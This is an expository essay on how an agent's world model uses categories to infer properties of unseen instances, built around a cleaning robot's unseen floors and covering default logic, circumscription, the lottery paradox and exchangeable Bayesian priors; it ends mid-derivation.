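# How an agent's world model represents a general category and fills in instances it has not seen

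## What an agent must represent to reason about floors it has not seen

An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a program that plays a game. Its world model is its internal representation of what things exist, what state they are in and how they change. No agent observes everything its actions depend on, so a useful world model also describes things the agent has never observed. The agent fills in these descriptions using what it has learned about other things of the same kind.

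A small example is enough to lay out the problem. A cleaning robot knows of twelve rooms and has seen four floors, three clean and one dirty, and it gives each of the eight unseen floors probability 0.8 of being clean. (That is a little more than the three in four it has observed, because the robot also brings a prior expectation about floors.)

"Floor" is a category, a general concept that covers many particular things, and the kitchen floor is one instance of it. A property is something that can be true of an instance, such as being clean or bearing weight. An instance is unseen if the agent has not observed its relevant property, even if the agent knows the instance exists. The ontology is the full set of categories, properties and relations available to the world model. It limits which mistakes the agent can make, because an agent whose ontology lacks the property "clean" cannot hold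 even a mistaken belief about whether the floor next door is clean.

*OntoPlan* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for household robots whose world model has three layers. An ontology layer declares types and relations, a static layer holds the lasting layout of the building, and a dynamic layer holds individual objects and their current states. For the cleaning robot, "floor" and "clean" would be in the ontology layer, the twelve rooms and their doors in the static layer, and "the kitchen floor is dirty" in the dynamic layer. General rules in the ontology add facts that nobody entered, such as that an object the robot is carrying must be in the same room as the robot. In one test building, such rules expanded 2,908 stated facts to 19,394. But OntoPlan assumes that the whole scene is observable, and its rules make only strict deductions, which cannot establish that something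 is clean from the fact that it is a floor.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a "world model". Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the term loosely defined and finds it applied to predictive dynamics models, learned simulators, and systems that generate future observations and actions together. A survey, *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), restricts it to models that predict how the environment changes under the robot's actions, which excludes a video generator whose footage merely looks plausible. In agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents and their relation to their surroundings, the wiki entry *World model* describes a model that is used to predict the outcomes of candidate actions and may be wrong to some degree. A broad definition is more convenient here because whether an unseen floor behind a closed door is clean is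 a question about the present state, which a definition limited to change would leave out.

An agent needs categories because it cannot keep a separate record of everything. John Wentworth's essay *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* starts from the premise that an agent that is part of the world cannot hold a complete copy of it, so its map has to discard information and still give reliable predictions about something. He uses the example of trees. Many things have leaves, bark and branches, and they resemble one another closely enough that a compressed map can predict features of a particular tree. Something with bark and branches probably has leaves too, even if the agent has not seen them. The category "floor" likewise lets the robot predict features of a particular floor, reliably for some properties and much less reliably for others.

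### Unseen floors and undiscovered floors

The eight floors in the example are all on the robot's list, and each has an entry in the world model with its state missing. Suppose a door that the robot thought led to a cupboard opens onto a thirteenth room. Until the robot finds this out, its world model has no entry for that room's floor, not even one with the state missing.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, build this difference into a household robot called HUME. A language model generates typed hypotheses about things missing from the robot's model. In their examples, an existence hypothesis is that there may be a plate in a certain fridge, and an attribute hypothesis is that the plate is orange. The attribute hypothesis depends on the existence hypothesis, since a plate that does not exist has no colour.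 The robot must be standing at the open fridge to test whether the plate is there, and must be holding the plate to test its colour.

The same dependence carries over to probabilities. If the robot thinks there is a 0.1 probability of a thirteenth room, and applies its usual 0.8 probability that a floor is clean, the probability that an undiscovered dirty floor exists is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. To do this calculation in general, the robot needs a model in which the number of objects is uncertain. *BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced a formal language for such models, which assign probabilities to possible worlds containing different numbers of objects. A small program in *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013), written in a related language, draws a number of balls at random, with an average of six, and then generates that many balls. A program for the robot would draw the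 number of rooms and then the state of each floor.

*Probabilistic Programming Concepts* uses "closed world assumption" to mean that the agent knows all the objects in advance. The term more often means that whatever is not known to be true counts as false, and it has that meaning from here on. The first assumption can hold without the second. For example, the robot may have a complete list of the twelve rooms and still not know the state of eight floors.

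### Properties that last and states that pass

Bearing weight is part of what makes something a floor, and a surface that gave way under a small robot would be a defective floor at best. A robot entering a new room can therefore assume with little risk that the floor will hold it, and a single observation that it does stays accurate for years. A floor may or may not be clean, and this changes over time, so even a correct observation that it is clean goes out of date.

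Hess (2015), in *Efficient Approaches to Cleaning with Mobile Robots*, met this difference in building a better vacuum cleaner. Robots commonly navigate with an occupancy grid, which divides the ground into cells and records which of them contain an obstacle. The usual method assumes that this record does not change. Hess kept the grid but dropped that assumption for dirt, which accumulates until somebody removes it. In his model polluting events arrive at random in each cell $c$ at an average rate $\lambda_c$, so if the robot last cleaned the cell at time $s$, the dirt it should expect at time $t$ is

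$$E[N_c(t)] = \lambda_c\,(t-s).$$

The robot estimates $\lambda_c$ by dividing all the dirt it has picked up in the cell by the total time over which that dirt gathered. Its sensor registers dirt only as the suction unit takes it in, so the robot must infer how dirty the floor is everywhere except directly beneath it. If a cell has never yielded any dirt, Hess sets its rate slightly above zero so that the robot never treats the cell as permanently clean. He tested the learning on a modified Roomba, scattering flour ten times, mostly in front of a desk and a cabinet. The test shows that the method can recover an uneven pattern of dirt, but it is weaker evidence about how real homes get dirty.

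In Hess's model only the robot cleans. If people also mop, an old observation loses its force in both directions, and a simple calculation shows where it ends up. Suppose, with invented rates, that a clean floor becomes dirty at 0.1 per day and a dirty one gets cleaned at 0.4 per day. In the long run floors are then clean 0.4/(0.1 + 0.4) = 80% of the time, and if $p_0$ is 1 for a floor last seen clean and 0 for one last seen dirty, the probability that it is clean $t$ days later is

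$$p(t) = 0.8 + (p_0 - 0.8)\,e^{-0.5t}.$$

If the robot last saw a floor clean, it gives the floor a 0.92 probability of being clean a day later and 0.81 a week later. If it last saw the floor dirty, the probabilities are 0.31 and 0.78. Both move toward the probability it gives to floors it has never visited, so an old enough observation no longer affects its estimate of whether the floor is clean.

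Mapping systems for robots do something similar with the positions of objects. According to the review of earlier work in *PreSIST* (2026), a common strategy is to reduce the probability that an object is still there as time passes since the robot last saw it. How fast the probability should fall depends on the object. For comparison, Canh, Zhang and Chong (2026), in *Which Objects Stay?*, include a hand-written table of how long various types of object stay put: one day for bread and newspapers, one to three days for mugs and phones, one to five years for sofas, and ten years for sinks and counters. They regard the category as a coarse guide, since one mug may sit in the same place for months while another moves every second day. Their own system, HiPer, starts with an expected stay of two days for both mugs, and its predictions for them diverge as it observes them daily.

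HiPer bases its starting estimate on the recorded histories of training objects that look similar and have a similar size, without using category labels. In simulated tests, this beat estimates based on the label. However, the labelling model named the exact type of object for only about a third of the tracks, so some of the deficit probably comes from bad labels and is little evidence of how useful a correct label would be.

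### "Unknown", "clean" and "clean with probability 0.8"

A world model can return one of three answers about a floor behind a closed door. It can return "unknown", as in HUME, where each hypothesis starts with the value Unknown and checking changes it to True or False. It can return "clean", as it would under a default rule such as "floors are clean unless known otherwise". Or it can return "clean with probability 0.8".

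The difference matters when the robot has to decide whether to check a floor. Suppose a trip to one room counts as a loss of 1 unit, for the time and battery used, and cleaning any dirt found there adds nothing. Each dirty floor left overnight counts as a loss of $c$. Skipping one unseen floor then has an expected loss of $0.2c$, so the trip is worth making when $c$ is above 5. The table gives the expected loss over all eight unseen floors on an ordinary evening, when $c$ is 3, and on the evening before guests arrive, when $c$ is 10.

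| Answer stored | Ordinary evening ($c$ = 3) | Before guests ($c$ = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown", plus a rule to check whatever is unknown | checks all eight: 8 | checks all eight: 8 |
| "Clean" | checks none: 4.8 | checks none: 16 |
| "Clean with probability 0.8" | checks none: 4.8 | checks all eight: 8 |

A robot that marks unseen floors "unknown" also needs a rule for what to do about them. If the rule were to ignore them instead of checking them, the robot would behave as if they were marked "clean". The robot does better in the table when it uses a probability, because its decision can then depend on the stakes, but the table also assumes that 0.8 is right. If half of the unseen floors were dirty, the average loss on the ordinary evening would be 12 for staying at home and 8 for checking them all, but the robot would still stay at home because it would be relying on 0.8.

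With the flat answer, a robot that has stored "clean" also never makes the trip that would correct a mistake, a weakness the table does not show. Xiao and colleagues call the general problem "silent failure", in which a robot carries out its plan despite having predicted some attribute wrongly, and nothing alerts it to the error. HUME addresses this by adding checking actions to the plan. However, it immediately accepts any hypothesis that has no condition for checking it, so in practice it combines "unknown" values with plain assumptions.

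### What competence implies about the model

So far all this takes for granted that the agent has a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that it might not need one, since the world can serve as its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result against this for agents that are good at many multi-step goals. Their environment has finitely many states, the agent observes all of them, and an action taken in a given state leads to any particular next state with a fixed probability $p$. The agent receives goals made of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, and on every one of them its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable. Anyone who can query the agent's choices can then compute an estimate $\hat p$ of each of these transition probabilities, and its error obeys

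$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{2p(1-p)\,/\,\big((n-1)(1-\delta)\big)}.$$

For a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of 101 steps, the estimate is off by at most about 0.075.

In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Take the chance that one pass of the mop gets the hall floor clean. The agent can aim for "in 100 passes, at most $k$ succeed" or for "more than $k$ succeed", and its first move commits it to one of the two. A perfect agent picks the likelier goal. As $k$ rises, it switches from the second goal to the first, and if it switches near $k = 70$, the chance of success per pass is near 0.7. The proof needs these multi-step goals. Richens and colleagues also show that the choices of an agent with only one-step goals may give no information about the transition probabilities.

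The theorem assumes that the agent observes its environment completely, however, and such an environment contains no closed doors. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and may act at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half. Oddly, as Cifuentes points out, the goals still refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without ever being able to tell. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent to which every state looked the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the transition probabilities. A result in *What Capable Agents Must Know* is closer to the robot's situation. Nayebi (2026) proves that, under partial observability, low average regret (a small shortfall from the best possible performance) requires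 a memory that works like a set of beliefs about what the agent cannot currently see.

These theorems are about predicting which state follows which, and they do not show that the model contains anything like the human category "floor". In the two recovery theorems, the mathematician supplies the list of states, and the method recovers the probabilities of moving between them. A robot could satisfy the theorem of Richens and colleagues with a large table that treated each of the twelve floors separately and recorded nothing they had in common. That table would work well in those twelve rooms but contain no information about the thirteenth.

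Any scheme that does better than the table has to settle four questions. The first is what the category stores, such as a rule, a frequency, or a collection of remembered examples. The second is what an unseen instance inherits from the category, and whether that is marked as a guess. The third is how the agent detects a wrong guess when it may never see the instance. The fourth is what harm the mistake does if nobody notices it in time.

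## Default rules in logic: "floors are clean unless known otherwise"

In 1974, Marvin Minsky proposed that an agent represents a category as a record with some entries already filled in, which he called a frame. A frame has named slots, and a slot may hold a value, a default to use when no specific value is known, or a small procedure that computes the value on request. Each frame also links to a more general one and inherits whatever it lacks. For example, the frame for a boy called Alex can inherit two legs from the frame for persons. If Alex has lost a leg, a "1" in his own slot for number of legs overrides the default.

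A few frames for the cleaning robot might look like this.

| Frame | Parent | Bears weight | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Surface | yes (default) | clean (default) |
| Workshop floor | Floor | (empty) | dirty (default) |
| Kitchen floor | Floor | (empty) | dirty (observed) |
| Study floor | Floor | (empty) | (empty) |

The robot has not seen the study, so its slot for the state of the study floor is empty. When a program looks up that slot, it finds no value, moves up to "Floor" and returns "clean". For the kitchen, it stops at the kitchen's own frame, where the slot is filled. If the robot finds dirt in the study, it writes "dirty" in the empty slot, and later look-ups stop there.

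But the program returns the same word, "clean", for the unseen study floor and for a floor the robot inspected an hour ago, unless the programmer also records where each value came from. And if a frame has two parents with different defaults, the answer may depend on which parent the program searches first. *How to Prefer More Specific Defaults in Terminological Default Logic* (Baader and Hollunder, 1992) points out that early frame systems had no well-defined formal semantics, so a default meant whatever the program did with it. Later systems, the forerunners of today's description logics, got an exact semantics by reading every description of a category as a statement without exceptions. *Embedding Defaults into Terminological Knowledge Representation Formalisms* (Baader and Hollunder, 1995) gives the example of a system that defines a mammal as an animal that feeds its young with milk.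 The system can work out that a platypus is a mammal, but its users cannot enter the rule that mammals normally bear live young, because the platypus lays eggs.

### Reiter's default logic

Standard logic has trouble with such rules because whatever follows from a set of premises still follows after someone adds more. "All floors are clean" is false because the kitchen floor is dirty, and "all floors are clean except the kitchen floor and..." needs a complete list of exceptions, which the robot cannot have for floors it has not seen. *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (Reiter 1979; journal version 1980) treats default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn, and adds a new kind of inference rule to produce them. Sacco (2024) uses "defeasible" for any reasoning whose conclusions one can retract, and keeps "default" for particular formal systems such as Reiter's.

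A default rule has the form

$$\frac{\alpha : \beta}{\gamma}$$

and means that if the agent believes the prerequisite $\alpha$, and the justification $\beta$ is consistent with everything it believes, it may conclude $\gamma$. The rule for floors is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Floor}(x) : \mathrm{Clean}(x)}{\mathrm{Clean}(x)}.$$

A default theory consists of a set $W$ of background facts and a set $D$ of such rules. An extension is a set of beliefs that the agent could end up with after applying the rules as far as they go. To test whether a set is an extension, one guesses the final set of beliefs $E$ and then tries to rebuild it from the facts:

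$$E_0 = W, \qquad E_{i+1} = E_i \cup \{\gamma \mid \tfrac{\alpha\,:\,\beta}{\gamma} \in D,\ \alpha \in Th(E_i),\ \neg\beta \notin Th(E)\}.$$

Here $Th(S)$ is everything that follows logically from $S$. The guess is right if the steps together produce exactly $Th(E)$. The consistency check uses the final set $E$, not just the beliefs built up so far, so that no rule can rest on an assumption that another rule later overturns.

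Suppose $W$ contains only Floor(study). One guess is that the robot ends up believing that the study floor is clean. Nothing in this guess implies ¬Clean(study), so the rule applies and adds Clean(study), which reproduces the guess. Another guess is that the robot ends up believing only Floor(study) and its logical consequences. The rule still applies and adds Clean(study), which is not in this guess, so the guess is wrong. The only extension is the first guess, in which the study floor is clean.

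Then the robot opens the door, sees mud and adds ¬Clean(study) to $W$. Any candidate set must now contain ¬Clean(study), so the rule cannot apply, and the only extension consists of the facts and what follows from them. If the robot recomputes the extension from scratch, it loses Clean(study) and anything it had concluded from it, such as that the study is ready for guests. A robot that stores its old conclusions must work out which to withdraw, and Reiter gives criteria for when such revision is necessary.

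With all twelve floors in $W$, the rule lets the robot conclude that all eight unseen floors are clean, but not the kitchen floor. The rule doesn't use the robot's tally of three clean floors in four, so the conclusions would be the same if the robot had seen ninety-nine clean floors in a hundred. Somebody decided beforehand that floors are clean often enough to justify the rule.

The floor rule is "normal", meaning that its justification and its conclusion are the same. A theory whose rules are all normal always has at least one extension, but a theory with other kinds of rules may have none. An example is a theory whose only rule is "if it is consistent to assume that a floor is clean, conclude that it is dirty". Applying this rule contradicts the assumption that justified it, but if the rule is not applied, there is no reason to believe that the floor is dirty, so the rule should apply.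 The theory therefore has no extension.

### Two rules that disagree

Suppose one of the unseen floors is in a workshop, and the designer adds a rule that workshop floors are dirty:

$$\frac{\mathrm{WorkshopFloor}(x) : \neg\mathrm{Clean}(x)}{\neg\mathrm{Clean}(x)}.$$

A workshop floor is also a floor, so it satisfies the prerequisites of both rules. If the robot applies the general rule, it believes that the floor is clean, which blocks the workshop rule. If it applies the workshop rule, it believes that the floor is dirty, which blocks the general rule. These choices produce two extensions, and Reiter's definition gives no reason to prefer either. A credulous reasoner accepts whatever holds in at least one extension, so it accepts both "clean" and "dirty". A sceptical reasoner accepts only what holds in every extension, so it has no opinion about whether the workshop floor is clean or dirty.

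Most people would say that the floor is dirty, because the workshop rule is about a narrower category. One way to get this result is to write the exception into the general rule:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Floor}(x) : \mathrm{Clean}(x) \wedge \neg\mathrm{WorkshopFloor}(x)}{\mathrm{Clean}(x)}.$$

The designer must then rewrite the rule for every new kind of exception, and because the rule is no longer normal, an extension is no longer guaranteed. Poole's *What the Lottery Paradox Tells Us About Default Reasoning* illustrates a subtler fault. Arms are usable by default unless broken, and someone remembers that a man called Matt had a broken arm but not which one. The system can consistently assume that the left arm is not the broken one, so it concludes that the left arm is usable. It reasons the same way about the right arm and concludes that Matt can use both. A robot that knew only that either the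 study or the guest room had become a workshop would likewise conclude that both floors were clean.

Baader and Hollunder rank the rules by the specificity of their categories, without changing them. Workshop floors are a kind of floor, so the workshop rule has priority. They then keep only those of Reiter's extensions that respect the ranking, which here leaves the one where the workshop floor is dirty. They prove that at least one such extension always exists if the rules are normal. Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, proposed preferring the most specific explanation when defaults conflict. Poole (1990), in *The Effect of Knowledge on Belief*, argues that this preference requires a distinction between background and contingent knowledge. In the robot's case, "every workshop floor is a floor" would be background knowledge, which determines which rule is more specific, and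 "this floor is in a workshop" would be contingent.

Specificity helps only when one category contains the other. Suppose there is also a rule that recently mopped floors are clean, and somebody mopped the workshop this morning. Neither "workshop floor" nor "recently mopped floor" contains the other, so both extensions remain, and the sceptical robot again draws no conclusion about whether the floor is clean.

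### The closed-world assumption and circumscription

The robot can reach the same conclusion about the study without any rule about floors. If its database lists the dirty floors and the study is not on the list, the robot can use the closed-world assumption to conclude that the study floor is clean. If the programmer had chosen to list the clean floors instead, the same assumption would lead the robot to conclude that all eight unseen floors are dirty.

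The assumption also fails if the robot learns that either the study floor or the guest-room floor is dirty, without learning which. Because it cannot prove that either floor in particular is dirty, it assumes that neither is, which contradicts what it has learned.

John McCarthy's circumscription avoids the contradiction. It starts with an ordinary logical statement, that every floor is clean unless it is abnormal:

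$$\forall x\,\big(\mathrm{Floor}(x) \wedge \neg\mathrm{Ab}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{Clean}(x)\big).$$

The robot then considers every situation compatible with its facts and keeps the "minimal" ones, in which the set of abnormal floors cannot shrink. The kitchen floor is dirty, so it has to be abnormal. No fact requires the study floor to be abnormal, so it is normal, and therefore clean, in every minimal situation. If the robot later sees dirt in the study, the study floor has to be abnormal too, and the robot no longer concludes that it is clean.

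Suppose the robot knows only that at least one of two floors, the study's or the guest room's, is dirty. In some minimal situations only the study floor is dirty, and in the others only the guest-room floor is. The robot therefore concludes that exactly one floor is dirty, which doesn't follow from what it knows. Reiter made this objection with a coin that lands on a chequered board and may touch a black square, a white square or both. Minimising the squares that the coin touches rules out "both". His own default logic leads to the same mistake with the two floors, since each of its two extensions contains one dirty floor and one clean one.

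A single predicate for abnormality is also too crude. The dirty kitchen floor would count as abnormal, so the rule that normal floors bear weight would no longer apply to it, and the robot could no longer infer that the floor is safe to drive on. Users of circumscription therefore give each kind of abnormality its own name. Delgrande and Rantsoudis build a similar idea into the logic itself, in which an individual is normal only with respect to a particular predicate. A bird may be normal with respect to flying but not building nests.

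The designer must also choose which other facts may vary while the robot minimises abnormality. Suppose workshop floors count as abnormal. If the robot has to hold fixed which floors are in workshops, it can conclude only that a floor in an unidentified room is either clean or in a workshop. Poole objects that this is just a new notation for "or" and no longer default reasoning. If the robot may also vary which floors are in workshops, it concludes that the floor is clean, but also that the room is not a workshop, which nobody told it.

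### A floor with no name

All the floors so far have had names, such as "the study floor". Suppose the robot knows only that there is a floor behind a certain door:

$$\exists x\,\big(\mathrm{Floor}(x) \wedge \mathrm{BehindDoor}(x)\big).$$

The test for an extension works only on rules without variables. Reiter therefore treats the floor rule, which contains the variable $x$, as shorthand for a list of rules, one for each name in the language. The floor behind the door has no name, so no rule on the list applies to it.

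Reiter's remedy is Skolemization, which replaces the statement above with Floor($b$) ∧ BehindDoor($b$), where $b$ is a new name. The floor rule then applies to $b$, and the robot concludes that there is a clean floor behind the door. In Baader and Hollunder's example, Tom has a child who is a doctor. If doctors are normally rich, it seems right to conclude that Tom has a rich child, and inventing a name for the child allows this conclusion.

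The conclusions then depend on the wording of the facts. *A Semantics for Open Normal Defaults via a Modified Preferential Approach* (Baader and Schlechta, 1993) shows this with two logically equivalent sets of facts. Translated to floors, the first set contains only "there is a dirty floor behind the door". The second also contains "there is a floor behind the door", which adds no information. From the first set, Reiter's method creates one name, for a floor that is dirty, and the floor rule cannot apply to it. From the second, it creates two names, $c$ for the dirty floor and $d$ for a floor with no recorded state. The rule applies to $d$, so the robot concludes that there is also a clean floor behind the door, which it would not conclude from the first set.

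Invented names also make the logic harder to compute. Baader and Hollunder proved that with Skolemization there may be no general procedure for deciding what follows by default, even when the underlying logic is decidable and there are only finitely many rules. A single rule can require endlessly many names. For example, the rule "doctors normally have a child who is a doctor" gives Tom a grandchild who is a doctor, then a great-grandchild, and so on.

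Baader and Hollunder therefore apply default rules only to individuals that the knowledge base already names. The number of rules without variables is then finite, and a program can compute every extension. They accept losing the conclusion that Tom has a rich child. Under this restriction, the eight unseen floors on the robot's list are clean by default, but the robot assumes nothing about the floor behind the door until that floor has its own entry.

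If a rule is read as a list of named cases, the robot may conclude that each floor it can name is clean and still be unable to conclude that all floors are clean, because some floors might not have names. It can reach that conclusion if it assumes that every object has a name, which logicians call domain closure. Lifschitz (1990), in *On Open Defaults*, avoids that assumption by letting the variable in a rule range over objects instead of names. As Baader and Schlechta explain, he takes each possible size of the universe separately and gives every object in it a temporary name. The robot can then conclude from the rule "anything is clean by default" that everything is clean. But if the rule has the prerequisite Floor($x$), the method still fails for the floor behind the door. That floor can be different objects in different possible situations, so no temporary name refers to a floor in all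 of them, and the rule never applies.

Baader and Schlechta use the rule to rank possible situations instead of treating it as a list. One situation is better than another if every floor that was clean stays clean, at least one dirty floor becomes clean, and there are no new dirty floors. Roughly, the robot believes whatever holds in the best situations, though a more careful definition replaces "best" where improvement can go on forever. The robot can then conclude that there is a clean floor behind the door and that all floors are clean. If it learns that there is a dirty floor somewhere, it concludes that all the others are clean. Oddly, if the kitchen and hall floors are both dirty, the robot concludes that "kitchen floor" and "hall floor" refer to the same floor unless somebody tells it that they are different, because this leaves the fewest exceptions.

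### Eight floors at once

The floor rule applies to each of the eight unseen floors. An extension contains everything that follows from its members, so it also contains "all eight unseen floors are clean". If the floors are independent and each is clean with probability 0.8, the probability that all eight are clean is $0.8^8 \approx 0.17$. If asked whether the unchecked rooms are ready for guests, the robot answers "yes" without qualification, and it is wrong about five times in six. It is wrong less often if the floors in a building tend to be alike.

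Now suppose the robot learns that at least one of the eight is dirty:

$$\neg\mathrm{Clean}(f_1) \vee \neg\mathrm{Clean}(f_2) \vee \dots \vee \neg\mathrm{Clean}(f_8).$$

The robot can apply the floor rule to any seven of the eight floors, which implies that the remaining one is dirty. This gives eight extensions, each with a different dirty floor. A credulous robot accepts both that the study floor is clean, which holds in seven extensions, and that it is dirty, which holds in one. A sceptical robot no longer believes that any particular floor is clean, but it believes that exactly one of the eight is dirty, because this holds in every extension.

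The probabilities look quite different. Given that at least one floor is dirty, the probability that the study floor is clean is

$$\frac{0.8\,(1-0.8^7)}{1-0.8^8} \approx 0.76,$$

which is only a little below the original 0.8. The probability that exactly one floor is dirty is about 0.40. So the sceptical robot drops eight beliefs that have hardly become less likely, and adopts one that is more likely false than true.

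The result also depends on how the floors are named. If the robot learns only that "some unseen floor is dirty", Reiter's method gives that floor a new name. Unless the robot also knows that this floor is one of the eight, it still believes that all eight are clean, as if the dirty one were a ninth. Baader and Schlechta note that applying rules name by name amounts to assuming that named individuals are more normal than others.

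This is a form of the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961. Each ticket in a large lottery will almost certainly lose, but anyone who believes that each one will lose, and combines those beliefs, must believe that no ticket will win. Poole shows that the same difficulty arises in default logics that do not mention probability. In one of his examples, people are innocent by default, but a crime has been committed, so somebody is guilty. A sceptical system can then conclude that either Judge Jones or Jack the Ripper is innocent, but not that Judge Jones is.

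Poole proves that no system can have all four of the properties in the table. Suppose floors are by default clean, dry and level, but every floor in a certain old house is dirty, wet or sloping. The robot knows nothing about one of these floors except that it is a floor. By the first property, it concludes separately that the floor is clean, dry and level. By the second, it joins these into one conclusion, which contradicts what it knows about the house. The third property lets the designer enter those rules and that fact together, and the fourth forbids the contradiction that follows.

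| Property | Systems that lack it, according to Poole |
|---|---|
| If all the system knows about a thing is its category, it applies the category's default | circumscription; systems that accept only what holds in every extension |
| If it concludes A and concludes B, it concludes "A and B" | many probabilistic systems; systems that accept whatever holds in one extension |
| It can store "at least one of these is false" and any defaults that do not directly conflict | inheritance systems, in which categories pass defaults down to narrower ones |
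| It never concludes what it knows to be false | none |

Poole found the problem by using Theorist, his own default reasoning program, and he expects it to be normal in large knowledge bases. Almost every kind of bird is unusual in some respect: emus do not fly, hummingbirds are tiny and sandpipers nest on the ground. If a system assumes that a bird called Tweety is typical in every respect, it rules out one kind after another until only the canary is left. When somebody adds that canaries are unusually bright, the system can no longer conclude that Tweety flies. Poole also doubts that a technical repair will help, because Matt's arms have nearly the same logical pattern as the lottery but people want the opposite answer. They accept that each ticket will lose, but not that Matt can use each arm.

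Another reply is that a default is a convention between the agent and its informants. "Floors are clean" means that anyone who tells the robot about a floor promises to say if it is dirty. Eight extensions would show that somebody had broken the promise, and the robot should ask which floor is dirty. Poole finds this view consistent, and it would suit a building whose staff keep a cleaning log, but it does not help with a floor that nobody has inspected. Judea Pearl gives defaults a probabilistic meaning that requires exceptions to be infinitesimally rare, and Poole thinks that anyone who uses this approach is also committed to the convention view. A rule that fails for one floor in five falls far short of Pearl's requirement.

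The philosopher John Pollock's theory handles these cases with a special principle called collective defeat, which says that when equally good arguments support several conclusions that cannot all be true, none of them stands. *The Collapse of Collective Defeat* (1992) criticises his reliance on a rule designed specifically for the paradox. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) proposes a revision that he says can distinguish true lottery cases from others that look like them. Doerpmund (1997), in *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning*, argues that Pollock's theory fails for the same reason as the logics Poole examined. Under collective defeat, the robot has no opinion about any of the eight floors, although each still has a probability of about 0.76 of being clean.

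Poole looks for a solution in comparing arguments. The short argument that the study floor is clean is that it is a floor and floors are clean. The argument that it is not clean must assume that the seven other floors are. If the robot always prefers the short argument, it can conclude of each floor that it is clean, as long as it does not combine these conclusions into the claim that all eight are clean.

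Probability theory explains why the robot should not combine its eight conclusions into one, since eight statements can each be likely even though they are unlikely to all be true. But then the robot should believe only that each floor is probably clean, and it is hard to limit this to questions about many floors. The robot has the same evidence about the study floor whether somebody asks about that floor alone or about all eight, so if it should conclude only "probably clean" when asked about all eight, it should do the same when asked about one.

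## A probabilistic model of unseen floors

If the robot should conclude only that the study floor is "probably clean", it needs a probability, and Reiter's floor rule doesn't give one. The robot has to calculate it from the floors it has seen and what it expected beforehand. The four seen floors are evidence about the other eight only if the robot assumes some connection between them. A common assumption is that the floors are interchangeable as far as the robot knows.

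### Exchangeable floors

Suppose the robot is about to inspect four floors, and the probability it assigns to a pattern of clean and dirty floors depends only on how many are dirty. For example, it thinks "kitchen dirty, the other three clean" is exactly as likely as "hall dirty, the other three clean". Its beliefs about the floors are then exchangeable. Write $X_i = 1$ if floor $i$ is clean and $0$ if it is dirty. *Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem* defines $X_1,\dots,X_n$ as exchangeable if, for every reordering $\sigma$, the shuffled list $(X_{\sigma(1)},\dots,X_{\sigma(n)})$ has the same joint distribution as $(X_1,\dots,X_n)$.

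Exchangeable floors need not be independent. If the robot thought each floor was clean with a known probability of 0.8, independently of the rest, it would learn nothing about unseen floors however many it inspected. Finding the kitchen floor dirty, for example, would not change its estimate for the hall.

Both the notion and the main theorem about it come from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, as Hintikka recounts in *Unknown Probabilities, Bayesianism, and de Finetti's Representation Theorem*. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, puts the theorem in terms of coins: exchangeable beliefs about an infinite sequence of yes-or-no observations are mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments. For floors, this means that the robot can reason as if the building had a fixed but unknown rate of cleanliness $\theta$, and each floor were clean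 with probability $\theta$ independently of the others. If $k$ of $n$ floors are clean, the probability of that particular pattern is

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,dF(\theta),$$

where $F$ describes how plausible the robot finds each rate. The rate is a latent variable, since the robot never observes it directly, and it resembles a natural latent in making the floors independent of one another once its value is fixed.

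The robot does not need to believe that the building has such a rate. Suppose an urn starts with one white ball and one black ball, and each ball drawn at random is put back with another of the same colour. *Polya's Urn* shows that the resulting sequences of colours have exactly the same probabilities as tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, even though the urn has no hidden bias and the chance of drawing each colour depends only on the current count of balls. In philosophy, Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic also predicts the next observation from a tally of earlier ones, and Romeijn's *Inductive Logic and Statistics* uses de Finetti's theorem to relate it to Bayesian inference about an unknown rate.

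The theorem requires an infinite sequence, so it may not hold for the robot's twelve rooms. Suppose the landlord guarantees that exactly one of the twelve floors is dirty, and the robot doesn't know which. Its beliefs are exchangeable, but each clean floor it finds makes the remaining ones more likely to be dirty. An unknown rate cannot produce this effect, because a clean floor would then either make the others more likely to be clean or leave their probability unchanged. *Finite forms of de Finetti's theorem on exchangeability* (Diaconis, 1977) addresses the finite case. The infinite theorem still applies if the robot would regard any number of further rooms in the same way as the twelve.

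Exchangeability also depends on what the robot knows about the rooms. Once it learns that one of them is a workshop, swapping that floor with the study's would change its probabilities. It needs a separate rate for workshop floors, or at least an adjustment. In this model a category is therefore a set of things that the agent treats as interchangeable, and the agent stores a distribution over the category's rate.

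### One unknown rate for twelve floors

A convenient way to describe the robot's uncertainty about $\theta$ is a Beta distribution, a curve over the rates from 0 to 1 whose height is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. The numbers $a$ and $b$ set its shape. If the robot sees $c$ clean floors and $d$ dirty ones, Bayes' rule multiplies the curve by the probability of those observations, $\theta^c(1-\theta)^d$. The result is another Beta distribution, with $a+c$ and $b+d$ in place of $a$ and $b$, and the probability that the next floor is clean is its mean:

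$$P(\text{next floor clean}) = \frac{a+c}{a+b+c+d}.$$

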